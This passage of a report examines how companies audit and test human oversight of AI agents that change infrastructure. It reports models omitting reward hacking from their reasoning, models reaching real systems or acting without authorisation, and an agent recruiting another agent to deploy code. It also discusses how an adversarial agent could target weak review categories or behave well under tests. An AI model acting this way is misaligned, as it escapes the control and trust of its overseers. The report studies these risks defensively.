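| SPIFFE | Gives the running agent an identity that it can prove cryptographically |
| OAuth token exchange | Issues a temporary credential that names both the agent and Elena |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the details of Elena's authorisation from one service to the next |
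| RATS | Provides evidence about the machine and software that produced a record |
| SCITT | Provides signed statements, and receipts showing that a log accepted them |

SPIFFE and OAuth help establish who acted, and RATS and SCITT help establish where a record came from. Under SCITT, the pipeline could sign a statement that it had applied plan `9c1e` in run 4127, and an independent log could return a receipt. The pipeline's owner would then find it hard to deny that the statement existed. But a signature only shows which key signed a text and that the text hasn't changed since, so an agent that could use the pipeline's key could sign a false statement.

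Nobody has yet turned these parts into a finished standard for auditing agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal is a draft by two individuals for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and the IETF hasn't endorsed it. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on the subject in May, and the request was turned down in July. A session did take place at the organisation's later meeting in San Francisco, where identifying agents was a recurring theme, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

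NIST is also at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way and how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, as Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports. NIST published design principles in October, but the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and offers no finished guide. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

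The shop doesn't have to wait. NIST points out that companies can already issue short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. A simple identifier shared by the pull request, the pipeline run and the cloud session would have been enough to trace the open port.

### The reasons agents give

Booth and colleagues ask about logging "actions and intent", which are very different things to record. The cloud provider can record an agent's actions independently of the agent, but the evidence of its intent is usually the agent's own written explanation. Tamper-proof storage prevents anyone from changing that explanation, but it may still be inaccurate.

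Agents usually attach a description to a pull request, which can save the reviewer time. For pull request 883, the agent might have written, "Opens port 5432 so that the new web servers can reach the order database." David would then know what to look for in the plan. The description is true, but it leaves out everyone else who could now reach the database.

Google's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model gives evidence that training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. The evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a program might pass a test by recognising it. Google analysed a training run in which the scoring process had access to the model's reasoning, so the training also put pressure on what the model wrote in that reasoning.

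*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

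Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

Google also examined a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But the first run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released, so the percentages don't indicate how often today's agents leave things out.

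The experiment also concerned reasoning that a model writes while it works, whereas an agent writes a pull request description for reviewers. If anything, descriptions may be more vulnerable. Reviewers will tend to reject a change whose description admits to a shortcut, so if a developer trains an agent on which of its changes reviewers approve, the agent could learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. A developer can hide a model's reasoning from the scoring process, as in Google's second run, but a company can't easily avoid judging the descriptions its reviewers read.

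At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. So an admission in an agent's reasoning is well worth investigating, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The shop should store the agent's description and any available reasoning, label them as the agent's own account, and keep them apart from Elena's request. A reviewer can then compare the request with the plan without relying on the agent's summary of either.

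### Who should read the record, and when

The entry that showed the open port was in the cloud provider's log from 14:32, but nobody at the shop looked at it until a stranger sent an email. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their architecture to prove afterwards what happened, and leave its use for stopping agents in real time outside their scope. The shop therefore has to decide separately who will read the record while there is still time to act:

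| When | Reader | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | A program that alerts the engineer on call | Cloud changes without an approved run, and any interruption in logging |
| The next working day | A colleague who wasn't involved | Every use of emergency access |
| Every week | A security engineer who doesn't approve agents' changes | A random sample of changes, traced from cloud event to request |
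| After an incident | The investigators, with the launcher and the approver | The whole chain, and similar changes by the same model version |

The program in the first row would have missed the open port, because the change had an approved run, but it would have caught the version in which the agent used Elena's credentials. The weekly sample of ten might have caught either, but it would have had only about a one-in-twelve chance of including any particular change. If tracing one change takes ten minutes, the sample would take less than two hours, while all 120 of a week's changes would take 20 hours.

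The record's readers also need limits on what they can see and how they can use it. The record may contain customers' details that an engineer pasted into a request, and it shows what each engineer asked for and how quickly each reviewer approved it. Flanagan asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. If managers used the record to rank engineers by speed, engineers would have a reason to keep their agents' work out of it.

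Finally, the shop has to keep the record for longer than the time between audits. If it deletes log entries after 30 days and an auditor reads them once a quarter, about two-thirds of the quarter's entries will be gone before the auditor sees them.

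## Testing whether people are still in charge

The shop could have every safeguard described so far and still not know whether its staff would stop a harmful change, because its settings show only what should happen. To find out, it has to stage the situations it worries about and measure the results.

### Planting faults in proposed changes

In a planted-fault test, a security engineer puts a known fault into a proposed change and sends it for review in the usual way. At the shop, the engineer would:

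1. copy a recent change by an agent and add one serious fault, such as a permission to delete orders, that a careful reader could find in the files or the plan;
2. put the faulty plan's fingerprint on a list of plans that the pipeline refuses to apply, and check that the refusal works;
3. submit the change from an agent's account on an ordinary working day;
4. count the fault as caught only if the reviewer refuses or questions the change because of it;
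5. withdraw the change and tell the reviewer about the test.

If the engineer forgets to block the plan from being applied, a reviewer who misses the planted fault will cause a real incident. The fault also has to get past the organization's policy rules, or the test will measure those rules instead of the reviewers.

Reviewers should know that the shop runs these tests, but not when. They should also receive copied changes with no fault, because someone who refuses everything would catch every planted fault. The faults should be rare, since reviewers who expect one every morning will read more carefully than they normally do. If reviewers read 40 changes a week, twenty planted faults over three months would be about 4% of what they read.

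Anthropic already tests AI reviewers in this way. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the security team tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers. A person must approve a new reviewer's comments until the team trusts it. People also check a sample of the changes that AI reviewers approve, weighted towards the riskier ones. Clinton doesn't publish a catch rate, but reports that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Testing against past incidents works for programs but less well for people, who may remember them.

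### Asking approvers to explain a change

A reviewer can also approve a sound change without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI-written research, and the shop could do something similar for infrastructure. The day after David approves a change, a colleague would show him its title and ask what it created or destroyed, who gained access, and how he would undo it. David shouldn't see the plan during the interview, because he could then answer from it even if he had never read it before.

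Someone who read the plan carefully may still forget it overnight, so one poor interview proves little about David. But if half of the shop's approvers can't say who gained access, forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation.

### Counting bypasses and timing recovery

An engineer can count changes made outside the pipeline by comparing a month of the cloud provider's log with the pipeline's runs. Suppose the log contains 4,000 changes, and 31 have no matching run. Of these, 29 match a recorded use of emergency access and two do not. The organization should investigate both and report them as a count, not a percentage, because their 0.05% share of all changes would shrink if agents made more changes through the pipeline.

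The rollback test starts when someone gives the order and ends when every server runs the old version and a test purchase succeeds. The suspension test measures how long it takes to stop every agent. It ends when the provider's log shows no further action by any agent, so it also catches agents that staff forgot about and temporary credentials that still work. The shop should run both tests with whoever is on call, because the engineer who designed the procedure may be unavailable when the shop needs to use it.

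### Letting an agent try to change its own gate

For this test, the shop builds a copy of its systems, gives an agent the same permissions it has in the real ones, and tells it to try to change every approval setting and log. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar precaution for sandboxes. The company asks outside evaluators to have a model try to escape its sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access, before they begin an evaluation.

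The shop should also test what the agent does when nobody tells it to attack anything. It could give the agent a task that requires approval and then withhold it. Anthropic warns that agents often look for workarounds when they can't complete a task, and an agent waiting in a long approval queue is in much the same position.

The test has to include any other agents that the tested agent can contact. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated production alerts but had no permission to deploy code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that a company should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on the instructions given to a model or on beliefs about what it can do.

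### A worked scorecard

Suppose the shop runs all the tests over three months and gets these invented results:

| Test | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 14 of 20 caught | True rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88% |
| Copied changes without a fault | 2 of 20 wrongly refused | Reviewers aren't simply refusing everything |
| Explanations | 9 of 15 approvers answered correctly | True rate could be anywhere from 32% to 84% |
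| Changes outside the pipeline | 2 unexplained in a month | Investigate both |
| Full rollback | 22 minutes | Meets the 30-minute target |
| Suspension of all agents | 47 minutes | Misses the 5-minute target |
| Agent's attempts on the gate and logs | 1 of 12 settings changed | Fail |

The range for the planted faults is a 95% confidence interval. If reviewers catch each fault independently with probability *p*, the chance that they catch at least 14 of 20 is

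P(14 or more) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 14 to 20.

At *p* = 0.46 this chance is about 2.5%, so a lower true rate would make the shop's result surprising. At *p* = 0.88, the chance of catching 14 or fewer is also about 2.5%.

If two serious faults a week reach the reviewers, they would miss about 12 a year at a true catch rate of 88% and about 56 at 46%. The shop also couldn't conclude that its reviewers had improved if they caught 17 of 20 the next time. Catching 140 of 200 would narrow the range to between 63% and 76%, but the shop would have to plant ten times as many faults. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives, because a few people do most of the reviewing and one careless reviewer could account for several misses.

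Suppose the reviewers caught all seven network faults, five of seven excessive permissions, and two of six migration scripts that deleted data. Six scripts are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result is a good reason to check that database engineers are reading such scripts, as the sorting rules require.

The shop shouldn't average the rows into a single grade. The agent failed to change eleven of the settings, but it did change the retention period of the access log, a change that should need approval from two people. The shop should fix this first. Suspension was slow because one agent held a credential that stayed valid for an hour.

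### Why approval counts and revert rates mislead

A reviewer who approved all twenty faulty changes would add twenty to the shop's approval count. Woodruff pointed out that approval speed also improves when reviewers stop reading. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), who directs engineering for Claude Code, advises managers to check that pull requests take less time to complete and that more edits involve Claude. Fung also warns them not to confuse throughput with success.

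Counts of review comments can mislead as well. Clinton reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but he is describing comments by AI reviewers. Those comments may well have improved the code, but they don't show that people understood it.

Revert rates miss harm that nobody notices, and a steady rate per change can hide growing harm. At the software company Honeycomb, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents grew roughly in proportion, according to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. A manager who looked only at incidents per change would have seen almost no difference, while customers faced about twice as many incidents.

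### An agent that works against its overseers

The scorecard mostly measures protection against mistakes. An adversarial agent wouldn't choose its faults at random. If it knew the shop's results, it would put the harm in a migration script, where reviewers caught only two of six. The gate can limit such an agent only if:

1. the agent has no other route to production;
2. people hold the keys that approve changes and control the gate;
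3. reviewers can recognise harm when they see it;
4. people can reverse a change faster than it does damage;
5. the AI that the gate restrains doesn't also maintain the gate.

Events in 2026 put all of these in doubt to some degree.

### Other routes to production

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest network so far, which has no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best result was a model's first success against a small, weakly defended network.

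Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

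The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. For the shop's question, the missing security team matters more than the head start. The shop's agent already works inside its network with valid credentials, so it would have a head start anyway, but fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed if somebody is reading the logs.

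Models have also reached real systems they had no permission to enter. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had done so during cybersecurity evaluations. Someone had mistakenly left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had used an unknown vulnerability to escape from a sealed sandbox.

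In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a test for which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. AISI later examined why the model had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks matter for infrastructure code because it often imports shared modules that a company's own reviewers never read.

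These incidents show that a company can't rule out other routes just by reading its own configuration. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access and even told them so. The incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, which reward persistence, so they don't show how often an agent doing ordinary infrastructure work would behave this way.

### Who holds the keys

People control access if no agent can use the accounts that approve changes, administer the gate or control the backups. Anthropic has cut the number of human and program accounts that can reach model weights or customer data at any time, which leaves fewer for an agent to take over.

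An agent that can break into a network may also be able to use an account an engineer has left logged in. The shop could therefore require someone to touch a physical security key for any change to the gate. The touch would show that a person was there, though not that they had understood the change.

No large company could ask for this on every change. At one minute each, 30,000 changes a day would take 500 hours, which is an eight-hour day for about 63 people. But changes to the gate are rare enough for the shop's administrators to confirm every one by hand.

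### Whether reviewers recognise harm

Reviewers can dismiss a real problem even after a program points it out. Anthropic trains its models on simulated tasks, called training environments, and uses automated monitors to find flawed ones. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer than necessary. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

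An infrastructure reviewer usually gets no such warning and, at companies like the one He and colleagues studied, has many more changes to review than before. AI reviewers don't fully solve the problem, since they can share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the change. They can also be deceived. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that its researcher got past Anthropic's internal monitors with modest effort, although it judged that current models would find this very hard.

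### Whether reversal is faster than damage

The shop's 22-minute rollback begins only when someone orders it. The time that matters runs from the harmful action until the harm stops, which includes the time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

An incident can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three incidents disclosed in July and a fourth from January. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth because it left out some evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which suggests such incidents are rare, but the fourth still took months to find.

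Since then, Anthropic has built a classifier for its high-risk evaluations that looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Deleting a database takes seconds, so the shop also has to block it in advance, as its policy rule and deletion protection do. For a slower attack, like the one on AISI's network, suspending every agent within 47 minutes might be quick enough if somebody notices the attack in the first few hours.

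### Anthropic's new source-control system

Anthropic's source-control redesign is the clearest example of an AI helping to build the system that controls its own changes. Source control is the software that stores a company's code and every version of it. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. Git, the system it had been using, couldn't handle that volume. The company replaced Git with its own system, Scion, in five months. It also built a code review tool called Antique and new software for managing access to the code.

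The September figure probably describes the busiest day. A version of the company's chart in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) shows about 17,000 merges a day early in the month and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the average for May.

Anthropic writes that Claude's ability to write code both created the problem and allowed the company to solve it quickly. In *Anthropic’s Scion*, Newman (2026) quotes the company as saying that seven people built Scion, Antique and about half a dozen related systems. Newman compares this with a similar migration at Google, which took more than four years and a larger team, though it was harder in some respects. Willison quotes one of Scion's engineers as saying that Claude is by far the system's heaviest user.

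So Claude helped to write the tools through which people review Claude's changes and decide who may make them. Nothing suggests that it put anything harmful in these tools. People directed the work, and Anthropic says that skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system in response to hypothetical concerns. Newman points out that Scion keeps its data in established storage services, so the team didn't have to build every part from scratch.

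The arrangement is still a poor way to restrain an adversarial AI. If a model put a subtle flaw into the code that checks approvals, every later review would depend on the flawed check. The team would have had to find it while building several systems at once, at a company whose volume of changes was growing roughly tenfold. A company in this position could keep the code that checks approvals and grants access small enough for people to read every line, and assign the reading to people who didn't work with the model. It could also rerun the planted-fault and gate tests after every update to the tools.

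The redesign affects reviewers too. Anthropic says that every bottleneck it removes immediately leads to more code. Slow source control limited how much reviewers could be asked to approve in a day, although it was never meant as a safeguard.

### Code review in the developers' risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports treat code review as one of several safeguards. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists pull request reviews among its "blocking interventions", along with sandboxes, classifiers and protection for model weights. An earlier report describes the threat that models might exploit their position when they write a lot of critical code, and rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings has since risen from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

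For infrastructure, the review may not involve a person. Anthropic lists "automated review of infrastructure code changes before they merge" among its safeguards. Clinton says whole codebases at the company have strict human approval processes, but he doesn't say whether the infrastructure code is among them.

The August report argues that the company's safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is misaligned in all contexts and nobody knows. It considers severe misalignment of that second kind very unlikely, and the low overall rating depends heavily on this judgment. Code review and the other safeguards would not justify the rating alone.

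METR has reviewed several of these reports, with varying access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version of an earlier report and found the evidence generally clear, but asked for more analysis in places. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it used extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

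Code review matters most to the report's section on misalignment, and the outside check on that section was less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A review of documents can't measure how many harmful changes Anthropic's code reviewers would catch, though it can find gaps in an argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is broader and covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its assessment ended in mid-March, before the surge in merges at Anthropic.

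### Two views of the gate

Supporters of the gate can accept all of this and still argue that it makes misconduct harder to commit and easier to detect. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of harmful changes, and an adversarial agent needs to get just one through. If the organization only rejects each change it catches and lets the agent carry on, the agent has an 83% chance of success within five attempts (1 − 0.7^5). If the organization suspends the agent and investigates after the first catch, the chance stays at 30%. A plan that needs three harmful changes in a row would succeed only 2.7% of the time (0.3^3). Without a gate, the agent could make all three changes without review.

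The gate also makes a bypass easier to interpret. An agent with no production credentials has to break in, which is hard to mistake for ordinary work. An agent with an administrator's credentials could do the same damage and leave only routine-looking log entries. The case at Anthropic where the gate stopped one agent from deploying a fix through another fits this argument, although the first agent was apparently trying to be helpful.

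Critics can use the same arithmetic. An adversarial agent would choose the kind of change that reviewers catch only a third of the time, so its first attempt would succeed 67% of the time and a three-step plan about 30% of the time. It might also behave well whenever it suspected a test, so a good scorecard result would be weak evidence of how it behaved otherwise. And a model that can compromise AISI's hardest network might be able to bypass the gate.

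Their strongest point is that managers may relax other precautions once they trust a safeguard. Anthropic relied on the configuration of its test environments and mostly checked transcripts afterwards, by sample. A company that trusts its approval step might likewise give its agents broader permissions, watch its logs less closely and postpone its restore drills. An adversarial agent could then do more harm there than at a company that knew it had no approval step.

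The supporters are right about companies that keep their other protections, and the critics are right about companies that relax those protections because a person approves each change. The supporters' case is stronger if a company doesn't use the most capable models for this work. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into AISI's network, and writing a network rule doesn't require the model that is best at hacking. A company can tell which group it is in by comparing its agents' permissions today with the ones they had before it introduced the approval gate.
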